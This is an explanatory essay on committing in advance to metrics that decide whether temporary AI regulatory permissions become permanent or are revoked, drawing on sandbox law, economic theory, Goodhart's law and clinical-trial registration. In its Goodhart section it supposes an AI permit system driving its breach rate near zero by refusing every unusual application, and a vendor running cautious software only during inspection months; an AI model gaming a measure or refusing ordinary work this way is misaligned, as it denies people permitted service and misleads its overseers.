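# Pre-committed metrics for making temporary AI permissions permanent or revoking them

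## How temporary permissions end

A temporary permission is a time-limited legal allowance to do what the ordinary rules forbid or have not yet approved. Regulators have long granted such permissions for medicines, vehicles and financial products, and several governments have recently begun granting them for artificial intelligence. Officials must later decide whether to make each exception part of ordinary law or end it. They can wait and decide on the evidence they have then, or they can commit in advance to a measured quantity, called the conversion metric, and the level it must reach. Supporters of committing in advance hope to keep the decision from depending on any particular politician's backing. Critics expect people to game the metric by raising the measured result without improving what it is meant to measure.

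In an invented example, a city's building code requires a human examiner to approve every building permit. The council votes to let an AI system approve the simple ones, for garden sheds, fences and decks, from 1 January to 31 December. The deputy mayor pushed the idea through. Homeowners who used to wait three weeks for an answer now get one in an afternoon.

The city could grant this permission by a one-off vote, as here, or through a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which selected firms operate under relaxed or adapted rules with supervision. The UK's financial regulator opened the first one in 2016, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* cites a 2025 count of 31 national sandboxes that focus on AI, and gives the usual testing period as three months to two years. Most British sandboxes only give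 firms a way to talk to the regulator, according to the UK technology department's *AI Growth Lab* (2025). Firms in those programmes hold no temporary permission, because no rule is lifted for them.

### Four endings

The city's permission lapses if nobody acts by the end of the year. This is usually arranged through a sunset clause, which ends a law or permission on a set date unless somebody renews it. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (2022) observes that sunset clauses are well regarded because they keep legislation from lingering on the statute book. A sunset clause alone does not require anyone to look at evidence. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) contrasts these clauses with general sunset laws like the one in Texas, where a commission reviews state agencies on a rotating schedule, with a self-evaluation, a staff analysis and public hearings.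 Utah's AI sandbox relies on permissions lapsing. A first test can run for 12 months, and the state can extend it twice by 12 months each time. After that, the ordinary rules apply in full, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Understanding Utah’s AI Sandbox*.

Renewal gives the city's system another year and postpones the decision. The grounds for renewal can be loose. Under the version of the Utah Administrative Code's *Regulatory Mitigation* rule in force in January 2025, officials deciding on an extension could consider whether the firm's participation had benefited the programme, whether they would learn more from continuing, and "any other relevant factor". The SANDBOX Act, a bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 and that Congress had not enacted as of February 2026, would go further by making renewal the default. Under the text in AGORA's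 *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), a waiver would last two years. The director of the White House science office would then have to grant up to four renewals on request, unless circumstances had materially changed or the firm had broken its agreement and could not fix the breach. A firm could operate under a waiver for ten years without anyone showing that the waiver did any good.

Conversion makes the permission permanent. In the invented city, the council amends the building code to allow AI approval of simple permits permanently, probably for rival vendors as well as the one that ran the trial. In Britain, DSIT has proposed a similar route, in which its AI Growth Lab would recommend "the conversion of successful pilots" into reform. It is also considering a power for ministers to make tested changes permanent by secondary legislation, which is quicker than passing a new Act. One stated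 aim is to spare firms an abrupt change in the rules when a pilot stops. The plan has moved slowly. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a written answer from June 2026 in which the responsible minister was still describing what the Lab "would be".

Revocation is the withdrawal of a permission before or at the end of its term. Unlike lapse, it requires a decision. Didenko (2019), in *Exit from a Sandbox and Next Steps*, lists typical grounds for ending a test early, including false information from the firm, its failure to carry out safeguards and the discovery of a major flaw. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) let state officials terminate an agreement "at any time and for any reason". The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reported on 4 December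 that EU member states had agreed that national sandboxes should have procedures to suspend or end experiments that fail or could cause harm.

### The six parts of a complete test

Suppose the council had attached the following text to its January vote. The state building inspectorate will choose 400 sites at random from those the AI system approved, visit them, and report on 1 November how many breach the building code. If the number is 12 (3 per cent) or fewer, the council will write AI approval of simple permits into the code. The permission ends on 31 December if the number is higher, if no report arrives, or if the council does nothing.

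This text has a metric (the share of approved sites in breach), a pass mark (3 per cent), a named measurer, a date, a consequence and a default (what happens to the permission if nobody decides anything). Leaving out any of the six makes the test fail in a different way.

If the council sets no metric, it has promised only to review whether the system "works well". In November the vendor shows that waiting times have fallen sharply, and the examiners' union shows photographs of unsafe decks. Both are right, so each councillor can pick the evidence that supports the conclusion they already held.

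If a metric has no pass mark, people will still argue over whether the system passed. Suppose inspectors find breaches at 4 per cent of sites, but nobody decided beforehand whether to compare that with zero or with the human examiners' own record. The sample must also be large enough to show whether the system meets the pass mark. If inspectors visited only 50 sites, a 3 per cent limit would allow one breach, and a system with a true breach rate of 6 per cent would still pass about 19 times in 100. With 400 visits and 12 breaches allowed, the same system would pass less than once in 100.

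If the council doesn't say who will count breaches, the vendor probably will, since it holds the records, and it may count only the ones that neighbours complain about. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* (2025), a guide for regulators, recommends giving the evaluation to a body that ranks above the authority that licensed the test.

If no date is set for the vote, whoever controls the agenda can choose when to hold it. Breach rates vary by chance over a year, so the deputy mayor can call the vote after a month that happened to have few breaches.

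Now suppose the text is complete except that it omits what the council must do after a pass or a fail. The inspectorate reports 5 per cent, a clear fail. The council can still renew the permission for another year without breaking any commitment.

The default determines whether the permission continues when the measurement fails, for example because inspectors fall behind and 1 November passes without a report. If the permission continues until somebody ends it, the vendor gains from every week of delay and has little reason to hand over its records promptly. If the permission lapses, homeowners may lose a service that was working well, and opponents gain from delay. Since either default favors one side, the council should choose one deliberately in January.

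Real sandboxes tend to have some of these parts and lack others. The OECD advises regulators to write performance indicators and the conditions of "success" into each testing plan, and to agree an exit plan before the test begins. It also warns them not to open a sandbox until they know that each possible exit is legally available. But the OECD counts a test as successful if it ran as planned, and success gives the firm no right to enter the market. The regulator may still prohibit the product, approve it under existing rules, or approve it with modifications to the product or the law, so the metric and pass mark have no fixed consequence. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that supervisors also usually have some discretion over what counts as success. Utah's 2026 amendments removed the state AI office's duty to work with participants to "establish benchmarks". The statute now requires each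 agreement to specify limits, safeguards, disclosures and reporting, but not a pass mark, although Utah's agreements on AI prescribing do contain written pass marks.

Some specialists would object that AI products differ too much for any fixed test. This is a sound objection to a single test for everyone, and *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (2026), a paper on technical assessment in AI sandboxes, rules out infrastructure that prescribes one fixed evaluation protocol because it would restrict the sectors a sandbox could serve. The objection has less force when a council writes one test for building permits and a health department writes another for scans, provided each does so before its own results come in.

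### How tightly the result binds

Two councils could adopt the same metric, pass mark and date and still bind themselves to very different degrees. Under an advisory test, councillors must receive the inspectorate's report, but they may make the permission permanent after a fail or end it after a pass. Under a gate, the council cannot make the permission permanent without a pass, but it may still refuse after one, for example because residents dislike the system. A self-executing test removes the later vote. The January ordinance itself provides that the building code changes on 31 December if the inspectorate certifies a pass, and that the permission ends if it does not.

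Lawyers already use similar gradations when they draft rules on who may enter a sandbox. The OECD distinguishes clauses that say an authority "must" approve a trial once the applicant meets the requirements, "should" approve it unless the case is atypical, or "may" approve it. One of its model texts is a gate, because it allows exemptions only "if specific preconditions are met" and lets the authority refuse them even then. The arrangements for what follows a sandbox are usually advisory. The OECD finds that sandboxes rarely lead immediately to new regulation, and that the changes that do follow tend to be to guidance and advice.

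Part of the reason is that an office cannot promise a consequence that only a legislature can deliver. Utah's AI office can recommend legislation to a committee each year but cannot enact it. According to Lawfare, the SANDBOX Act would have the White House science office send Congress an annual message naming regulations to rescind or amend permanently, and Congress could act on it through a streamlined procedure. This would speed up permanent changes but would not tie the vote to any measured result.

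The council can repeal even a self-executing test, but the test changes who needs a majority. Supporters of the AI system would ordinarily need one to make the permission permanent. Once the system passes a self-executing test, the permission becomes permanent unless opponents assemble a majority to stop it. Revocation and conversion can follow different rules. A cautious city could make revocation self-executing, so that approvals stop on the day inspectors confirm a fifth dangerous deck, but still require a council vote to make the permission permanent.

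### Widening a permission during the trial

In many trials, regulators set narrow limits first and relax them if the trial proves safer than they feared. The OECD recommends this because the risks often become clear only after testing begins. In the invented city, the council might let the system move from sheds and fences to single-storey house extensions in April if inspectors find no more than three breaches at the first 100 sites.

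A rule like that also has a metric and a pass mark, but it decides only whether to widen the trial, which takes less evidence than making the permission permanent. A widened trial still has its end date and its inspectors, and the council can narrow it again the following week. Conversion usually removes the extra supervision and covers future versions of the software that nobody has yet inspected. Evidence from the early stage is also a poor guide to harder work. A low breach rate on fences is weak evidence of how the system handles load-bearing walls, and if the November sample mixes the two, a large number of easy fences can hide a poor record on extensions. A city that widens its trial therefore needs a separate sample of the harder cases before it converts. It should also expect more pressure to convert, because each widening adds builders and homeowners who rely on the system.

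### Dependence on a political champion

A political champion is a person in power whose personal support keeps a temporary permission in force or gets it made permanent. The deputy mayor is one, and the outcome depends on whether she stays in office rather than on the system's results. If she loses her seat in September, the permission may lapse in December even if the system performed well. If she stays, it may survive a bad inspection report.

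Dependence of this kind is measurable in principle. Compare permissions with similar results, and take the conversion rate where the champion stayed in office minus the rate where the champion left. Say that, among permissions without a fixed test, 80 per cent convert when the champion stays and 30 per cent when the champion goes, a gap of 50 points. If the figures among permissions with a fixed test are 70 and 60 per cent, the gap is 10 points, and the fixed test is associated with 40 points less dependence. (These numbers are invented too.)

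A gap like that could still mislead, because champions may agree to a fixed test only when they expect the permission to pass, or when it already has broad support and hardly needs them. The most informative cases are therefore those where the champion left for reasons unrelated to the permission, such as a term limit or an illness. If a permission failed its test and ended while its champion was still in office and fighting for it, that would also suggest the test decided the outcome, since few other explanations fit. Researchers would need to check who wrote the test and whether anyone amended it halfway, because a champion who can no longer sway the final vote may have set an easy pass mark at the start.

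A similar measurement exists for a smaller kind of decision. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed 30 US cities that had run 73 randomised trials of "nudges", small changes to official communications meant to alter how residents respond. The cities adopted the new version in 27 per cent of cases, and the strength of the evidence did not strongly predict which ones. Collins (2024), in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, points out that the cities adopted 25 per cent of the treatments whose estimated effect was negative. The best predictor was whether the trial had altered a communication the city already sent out. In a 2022 draft, the economists also examined whether the staff member who worked on the trial was still involved, a fair stand-in for a low-level champion. Rewording a letter is very different from changing a building code, but the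 study suggests that good measurement alone may do little to influence a decision if nobody has agreed beforehand what the result will trigger.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theory can identify when a fixed test should help and when it should invite gaming, but not how large either effect would be. Experiments and field studies can show that people manipulate a measure once something depends on it, though mostly in schools, hospitals and offices, where no legal permission was at stake. Drug regulation provides large cohorts. Under accelerated approval, for instance, the US regulator admits a medicine on an early sign of benefit and requires a confirming trial afterwards, so researchers can count how often the trial was on time and see what followed a failure. Where health payment schemes have a written legal test for permanence, researchers can count how many trial schemes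 pass it. Case histories can show who decided what and when, and whether a champion was present, but not what would have happened under a different rule. The first AI agreements with pass marks show what officials are willing to put in writing, but they are too new to provide much other evidence.

Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, found plenty of theory about temporary legislation but little empirical work. The gap is wider for AI. Recent papers on AI sandboxes deal with how to design and run them, and no published study appears to have compared AI permissions with and without fixed metrics. Any estimate of the metrics' effect has to come by analogy from medicines, payment schemes and older pilots, where the thing on trial usually changed less from month to month than software does.

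## Arguments for and against fixing the test in advance

The main argument for committing in advance comes from economics. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that a government can do worse by always choosing the best policy for the current situation than by committing to a rule in advance, even if it is well informed, plans far ahead and wants only what the public wants. This is because people act today on what they expect the government to do later.

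### Time inconsistency

Kydland and Prescott give the example of a flood plain where the public would be better off if nobody built houses. If people build there anyway, the government's best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People can predict this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. It could announce that it will never build any, but nobody would believe it. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent because it is the best plan when the government makes it but not the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. A law against building on the flood plain would avoid the problem.

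Their two-period model identifies where the loss comes from. Let x₁ be what people do in the first period and π₂ the policy the government adopts in the second. A government that waits until the second period to choose π₂ takes x₁ as given. A government that chose π₂ at the start would also count this term:

(effect of π₂ on x₁) × (effect of x₁ on public welfare)

Waiting and committing lead to the same policy only if one of these effects is zero.

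For a temporary permission, x₁ is what the vendor and the city do during the trial, and π₂ is the decision at the end. In the invented city, suppose a system with a 5 per cent breach rate would do 8 units of harm and 5 units of good over the following year. In January, the council would want to end it. By December, the city has dismissed its human examiners, and replacing them would cost 4 units. Keeping the system now loses 3 units and ending it loses 4, so a sensible council keeps it. The vendor can foresee this in January, so it has little reason to lower the breach rate and good reason to persuade the city to dismiss its examiners early. If the permission ended automatically when the system failed the test, and the vendor believed the council would let that happen, the vendor would have to try to lower the breach rate.

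Vendors can suffer from the same problem. Kydland and Prescott also give the example of patents. Once somebody has invented something, the public gains most if everyone may copy it, but a government that allowed this would discourage future inventions. Likewise, a vendor might pay for a careful trial and pass, only for the council to refuse to make the permission permanent because an election is near. A vendor that expects this will spend less on the trial. A credible promise to convert the permission after a pass gives the vendor a reason to invest.

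Kydland and Prescott also note that a change of administration immediately affects what people expect and therefore what they do. If a permission depends on the deputy mayor, the vendor may stop investing as soon as she falls behind in the polls, months before anyone votes on the permission.

The theory has limits here because Kydland and Prescott assumed an agreed and fixed social objective, whereas people who argue about AI permissions often disagree about goals. The model also shows that discretion has disadvantages, but not that any particular rule would work better. A rule need not be rigid, however. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* points out that a rule can prescribe different responses to different circumstances, as long as policymakers choose the responses beforehand. A conversion metric does this by assigning one outcome to a pass and another to a fail.

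### Learning from a trial

Legal scholars make a separate argument for temporary permissions, based on what officials learn from them. In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) treats a temporary law as a decision made in stages. When the law comes up for renewal, legislators know at least as much as they did at the start, and any panic that prompted the law has had time to fade. Lobbyists also have more reason to be honest, because legislators who discover they were misled can punish them at the next renewal.

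Listokin (2008), in *Learning Through Policy Variation*, goes further and argues that governments should sometimes try policies they expect to fail, because they can end a failed policy early and keep a successful one indefinitely. Suppose the existing policy brings $50 of benefit a year. A new one costs $20 to introduce and has a 20 per cent chance of bringing $120 a year and an 80 per cent chance of bringing nothing, an average of only $24 a year. If the government can return to the old policy after one year, trying the new one first is still worth about $584 at a 10 per cent discount rate, against $500 for keeping the old policy.

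This result depends on the government being able to stop the policy. If it must keep the new policy for four years before dropping it, the value of trying it falls to about $493, and the government should leave things as they are. A temporary permission that nobody will dare to end is therefore worth much less than it appears. For irreversible policies, Listokin recommends waiting if officials can learn about the effects some other way. In one example, waiting is worth $874 and acting at once is worth $700. A city might wait for another city's results before letting an AI system handle irreversible decisions, such as demolition permits for historic buildings.

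McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, start from the principle that rules, even old ones, should reflect what experts know today. Under planned adaptation, a regulator commits from the start to gathering new evidence and revisiting the rule. Oye (2016), in *Lessons of the Past*, describes a medical version. The regulator approves a drug early for a limited group of patients, follows them closely through registries and electronic health records, and then adapts the licence.

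These are good arguments for running a trial and reviewing it, but both can be done without a pass mark. A regulator can promise a review without promising any particular response to the findings. Gersen concedes that legislators may ignore the evidence, and mentions a hiring tax credit that Congress made permanent despite extensive evidence that it had little or no influence on hiring. The argument for a pass mark is strongest where officials would otherwise collect good evidence and disregard it.

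Gersen also suggests that legislators may find milestones harder to specify in advance than venture capitalists do, who fund start-ups in stages and can stop funding a firm that misses one. That is surely true for a tax reform or an anti-terrorism law, but less so for an AI's permission to approve garden sheds, because inspectors can visit the sites and count the breaches.

A trial can also mislead because people know it is temporary. Gersen observes that they may rush to use a benefit before it ends, or put off costly changes that a permanent law would have made worthwhile. Homeowners who fear that fast approvals will stop in December may all apply in autumn, making demand look higher than it is. A vendor might keep extra engineers on the project during the trial year and move them elsewhere once the permission is permanent. A fixed test cannot correct for this because it measures behavior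 during the trial. The council would need to keep inspecting after the permission becomes permanent and retain the power to revoke it.

### The lobby for renewal

On 1 January no homeowners in the invented city rely on same-day approvals. By December many do, and the city also has builders who plan their work around them, a vendor with staff and investors, and officials who have publicly backed the project. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, reviews psychological research on why such people fight hard to keep a programme. People mind losing something more than they value gaining it, so those who benefit from an existing programme lobby harder than those who would benefit from changing it. Officials who launched a programme tend to go on believing in it, because otherwise they would have to admit a mistake. The people it harms are harder to organise. For example, a man whose cellar floods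 because of his neighbour's new deck may never learn that an AI system approved the deck.

A test written in January may be fairer because most of this lobby does not exist yet. Supporters who expect a low breach rate and opponents who expect a high one can also agree on a pass mark, since each side expects to win. By December they know the result, and the losing side will argue for a different pass mark.

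Some scholars make a similar argument about legislative rules in general, comparing legislators who don't know whom a rule will help to people behind John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", who choose principles without knowing their own place in society. Kysar finds this comparison attractive as an ideal but a poor description of legislatures, which can change or evade their own rules once they know who gains. It also only partly fits the invented city, where the homeowners and builders don't yet know that they will depend on the system, but the vendor and the deputy mayor, who may draft the test, already know what they want. The council could write the test before it chooses a vendor, and have somebody other than the deputy mayor set the pass mark.

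### Renewal as an occasion for lobbying

Kysar's larger complaint is that temporary laws encourage lobbying. Each time a law is about to expire, legislators can collect campaign contributions and other favours from the groups that depend on it. Kysar quotes a lobbyist who said that with temporary tax breaks "you always have someone who will help pay the mortgage". A member of Congress, asked why these tax breaks were not permanent, replied, "I'd lose all my friends!" Legislators could also threaten to repeal a permanent law, but that threat would be weaker because repeal requires a majority, while a temporary law expires if they do nothing.

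Gersen is less sure that temporary laws increase lobbying overall. A two-year law is worth less to an interest group than a permanent one, so the group should be willing to pay less for it. But the lower price may let smaller groups lobby too, and Gersen regards any estimate of the net effect as highly speculative.

Even if Kysar is right, the complaint applies much more to repeated discretionary renewals than to a test with a fixed consequence. If the building code changes automatically after a pass, councillors have no renewal vote to trade in December. Lobbyists would concentrate on the drafting in January and on whoever counts the breaches. That might be an improvement, since the pass mark is public and people can compare it with the human examiners' record. But the politicians who gain most from repeated renewals have the least reason to adopt such a test.

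Lawmakers may also break their commitment to a test. Kysar notes that the US Congress regularly departs from its own budget rules because no outside body enforces them. A council that writes its own test also has no outside enforcer. The commitment is firmer when a higher authority imposes it, such as when a state statute binds a city or agency, because those who dislike the result cannot repeal the rule themselves. Kysar recommends against temporary laws, but less strongly for experiments, where these problems are less likely to arise.

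### Unlisted harms and later majorities

Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't say what should happen in some situation that may arise. Any test that officials write before a trial will also be incomplete. Suppose the AI system approves decks that comply with the building code but drain rainwater onto neighbouring land. Only 2 per cent of sites breach the code, so the system passes, although runoff from the decks has flooded dozens of cellars. Nobody thought to include drainage in the test in January because the human examiners had always noticed it without being told to.

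A longer list of measures would help, but officials can't list a harm that nobody has imagined. They can, however, require the system to pass the test before its permission becomes permanent, and keep a general power to revoke that permission throughout the trial and afterwards. The council could then stop the system over drainage without pretending that it had failed the breach test.

Sabel and Simon's *Minimalism and Experimentalism in the Administrative State* describes an approach in which central government gives local units broad discretion, measures their performance, and uses the results to keep revising its standards. Someone who takes this view could reasonably object to choosing a number in January and ignoring everything the city learns by June. But the city can revise the standard for the next trial as often as it likes, and the danger is only in changing the current trial's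 standard after seeing the results. If the council discovers in June that it chose a bad measure, it can still change the measure fairly, provided no council member has seen the inspection figures and the council publishes its reasons.

Another objection is that a fixed test takes a decision away from the people in office when it matters. Residents may have elected a new council in October because they dislike AI approvals. Kysar raises a similar concern about sunset clauses, which restore an earlier majority's policy unless the current majority acts. Expiring laws also take up legislators' time. Kysar cites a 1992 study which found that such laws significantly constrained the agendas of 56 per cent of congressional committee chairs. But permanent laws also bind later majorities, because they are difficult to repeal, and Kysar does not conclude that temporary laws are always worse in this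 respect.

The new council could still repeal the test by majority vote. The January council also made a democratic judgement when it chose 3 per cent. Deciding how many unsafe decks a city should accept in exchange for faster permits is a question of values, which councillors can debate in January as well as in December. The objection is strongest against a self-executing conversion, because a gate leaves the new majority free to say no.

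### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Critics of fixed tests most often worry about gaming. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the more a number matters to decisions, the more people are tempted to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to track. Under Goodhart's law, even a vendor that sincerely tries to lower its breach rate may weaken the link between that rate and safety.

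Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the best-known formal account in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). They considered a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A simple version fits the invented city. The vendor's engineers spend a weeks on preventing code breaches, which inspectors count, and b weeks on drainage, which they don't. The public needs both, so let the benefit be

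B = a × b

Suppose the vendor will work 10 weeks for the sake of its reputation and doesn't care how it divides them. If no reward depends on the measurement, the council can ask for an even split, and B = 5 × 5 = 25. If the council instead pays the vendor an amount r for every week's worth of progress on breaches, each week the vendor moves from drainage to breaches earns it r for no extra work. It chooses a = 10 and b = 0, and B falls to zero, however small r is. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that in a case like this the employer should pay a flat wage with no reward for measured performance.

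In this example, a pass mark is less dangerous than the steady reward because a vendor gains nothing by exceeding it. If six weeks of work on breaches are enough to pass, the vendor is still willing to spend the other four on drainage, and B = 6 × 4 = 24. If passing takes all ten weeks, B is zero again. So a very strict pass mark on one narrow measure can do more harm than a moderate one.

The council could also set a floor for each task, so that the vendor passes only with at least five weeks' worth of progress on both. That brings B back to 25. The floors must be separate, because if the council required only a combined score of ten, the vendor could again ignore drainage and pass. But each extra floor gives a good system another chance to fail through bad luck. A good system with an independent 95 per cent chance of clearing each of five floors has only a 77 per cent chance of clearing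 them all. So the council should reserve floors for serious harms and leave the rest to ordinary supervision.

### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can stop tracking the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Each needs a different remedy.

The regressional variant comes from luck. Suppose ten vendors hold temporary permissions and the city makes them permanent for the vendor with the lowest breach rate. That vendor is probably better than average, but it probably also had a lucky sample, so its breach rate is likely to rise later even if nobody has cheated. To account for this, the city can take a fresh sample from that vendor before making its permissions permanent.

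The extremal variant occurs when a measure moves far outside its usual range. Among ordinary systems, a lower breach rate probably means safer permits. But a system could bring its rate close to zero by refusing every application that is even slightly unusual, and the homeowners it refused might then build without a permit. Requiring the system to approve a minimum share of applications would make this harder.

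In the causal variant, people change the measure without changing what it used to indicate. Dangerous decks lead to complaints, so a city might use the number of complaints as its metric. The vendor could then cut complaints by hiding the complaint form, without making the decks any safer. Inspecting the decks avoids this problem.

In the adversarial variant, someone who knows the metric exploits it to serve other goals. The vendor might run a cautious version of its software in the months when inspectors draw their sample and a looser one for the rest of the year. Inspectors can respond by waiting until the approvals have gone out and then sampling sites at random from the whole year. They can also require the vendor to log every change to the software.

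Hiding or rotating the measures is another defence against gaming. Suppose the council announces that after the trial it will choose either breaches or drainage at random, check only that measure, and require at least five weeks' worth of progress on it. A vendor that spends all ten weeks on breaches has a 50% chance of passing, while one that splits its effort evenly always passes. The council gets a balanced effort and pays for only one set of inspections.

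If the measure is kept secret, however, a vendor can fairly complain about failing a test it had never heard of, and officials could choose a measure that gives the result they want. Only the final choice needs to be unpredictable, so the council can address both problems by publishing the full list of possible measures in January and drawing lots in public in November.

### Comparing a champion with a fixed test

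It is possible to work out how much gaming the case for a fixed test can survive. All the numbers here are invented.

Suppose a temporary permission is good with probability 0.6 and bad with probability 0.4. Converting a good one is worth 1, converting a bad one is worth −2, and letting either lapse is worth 0. Without a fixed test, the permission needs a champion. The champion is in office at the time of the decision with probability 0.5, and then converts 85 per cent of good permissions and 30 per cent of bad ones. If the champion has gone, nothing converts. The expected value is

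0.5 × (0.6 × 0.85 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.30 × 2) = 0.135

A fixed test that works whoever is in office, and that passes 90 per cent of good permissions and 20 per cent of bad ones, is worth

0.6 × 0.90 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.20 × 2 = 0.38

If gaming raises the share of bad permissions that pass the test to g, the test is worth 0.54 − 0.8g. This equals 0.135 when g is about 0.51, so the test keeps its advantage until roughly half of all bad permissions pass. The table gives the same calculation with one assumption changed at a time.

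| Assumption changed | Value with champion | Value with fixed test | Share of bad permissions passing at which the advantage disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.135 | 0.38 | 51% |
| Someone with the champion's judgement always decides | 0.27 | 0.38 | 34% |
| The champion converts only 10% of bad permissions | 0.215 | 0.38 | 41% |
| Converting a bad permission costs 4 instead of 2 | 0.015 | 0.22 | 33% |
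| Only 40% of permissions are good | −0.01 | 0.12 | 31% |

More than half of the test's original advantage comes from assuming that no temporary permission becomes permanent once the politician championing it leaves. If a successor would judge just as well, the value without a test doubles to 0.27, and much less gaming would be enough to cancel the test's advantage. A fixed test is therefore most useful where permissions depend on one politician, and less useful where a competent agency would decide sensibly whoever is in charge.

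The calculation favours the champion by assuming that gaming affects only the test. A vendor that can mislead inspectors can probably also mislead a politician who already wants to believe the figures. The calculation also favours the test, because it takes the 90 and 20 per cent as given. A careless council might choose a metric that separates good systems from bad ones much less well, even if nobody games it.

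### When to override the result

An override lets somebody set aside the test result for stated reasons. In the same calculation, if an independent panel can block conversion after a pass, and it catches half of the bad permissions that passed while wrongly blocking 5 per cent of the good ones, the value of the test rises from 0.38 to 0.43. The panel is far more useful when gaming is common. With enough gaming to erase the test's advantage if there were no panel, adding the panel raises the test's value from 0.135 to 0.31.

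Overrides that convert a failed permission into a permanent one are much harder to defend. About 84 per cent of the permissions that fail the ungamed test are bad. If the champion, when in office, could convert failures at the same rates as before, the value of the test would fall from 0.38 to 0.31. The rules for blocking a conversion and for overriding a failure should therefore differ. A panel might block conversion on its own authority, while a vendor that failed could ask only for a new trial with a fresh sample.

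The panel also needs to know what counts as a good reason. It should be able to act on facts that were not known when the test was written, such as flooded cellars or evidence that the vendor changed its software for the inspections. It should not be able to decide that 5 per cent is acceptable after all, since the council settled that question in January. The line will sometimes be unclear, so the panel should have to publish its reasons by a deadline so that others can judge whether it has found something new or merely dislikes the result. After a block, the permission should either lapse or go through one further trial of fixed length. Otherwise the panel could leave a permission undecided for years, and the yearly lobbying that Kysar describes would return.

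An override weakens the commitment because a vendor that expects the panel to block its permission for political reasons will invest less in the trial, as Kydland and Prescott's argument implies. But even if a bad panel blocked half of all passing permissions at random, the test would still be worth 0.19, compared with 0.135 for relying on the champion.

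## Registered trials and randomised policy pilots

Medical researchers have more experience than regulators of committing to a test in advance. Before a clinical trial produces results, its investigators should pre-register its primary outcome, which means recording the main thing they will measure in a public register such as ClinicalTrials.gov. A primary outcome is similar to a conversion metric, and the usual threshold for statistical significance to a pass mark, so registered trials can show whether naming both beforehand changes what people report afterwards.

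A change should be expected because choosing which outcome to report after seeing the results makes false positives more likely. If a useless drug has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to have an effect on any one outcome, investigators who measure 12 independent outcomes and report whichever looks best will find an apparent effect 46 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95¹²). The outcomes in a real trial overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5 per cent.

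### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 trials that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded between 1970 and 2012. Each tested a drug or dietary supplement for cardiovascular disease and cost more than $500,000 a year. Kaplan and Irvin chose large trials because investigators nearly always publish them, whatever the result. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 per cent) published from 2000 onwards. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

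About the same share of the earlier and later trials tested the treatment against a placebo, so the later trials did not face tougher comparisons. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If investigators had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, nearly half of the later trials could have reported a success, not far below the earlier rate.

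But other things also changed around 2000, when registration began. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin therefore don't claim that registration caused the fall in positive results. Total deaths offer a partial check, because investigators can't easily redefine a death. If registration explained the whole fall, the share of trials finding a significant reduction in deaths should hardly have changed. It fell from five of the 24 earlier trials that reported total deaths to at most one of the 25 later trials, but the numbers are too small to tell whether that was chance.

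By contrast, *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were just as likely as unregistered ones to favour the drug, even after allowing for sample size and industry sponsorship. This may be because sponsors registered the trials they expected to go well.

### Switched outcomes

A register entry constrains investigators only if somebody compares it with the final paper. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) made this comparison for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They listed every outcome the investigators had named before the trial and searched the paper for each one. If the paper disclosed a change, they counted the outcome as correctly reported, since there are often good reasons to change a plan. All five journals had endorsed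 the CONSORT guidelines, which require this disclosure.

The papers correctly reported 76 per cent of the 97 planned primary outcomes and 55 per cent of the 818 planned secondary ones. They also contained 365 new outcomes, more than five per trial, that the investigators had not disclosed as new. Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that needed correcting. The team sent the journals a letter about each of these trials, and the journals published 23 of these letters.

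| Journal | Trials | Trials with a public protocol written beforehand | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Correction letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 86% | 96% | 20 | 0 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 54% | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 13% | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 0% | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 0% | 25% | 2 | 2 |

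Journals with more publicly available protocols (full trial plans) also had more accurate primary outcomes, perhaps because a detailed public plan is harder to abandon quietly. But the comparison covers only five journals, two of which contributed just eight trials between them. The pattern also does not hold for secondary outcomes, on which the *New England Journal of Medicine* did worse than three of the other four journals.

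Some editors did not accept the standard their journals had endorsed. The *New England Journal of Medicine* told the team that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report, and *Annals* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it did not change the main results.

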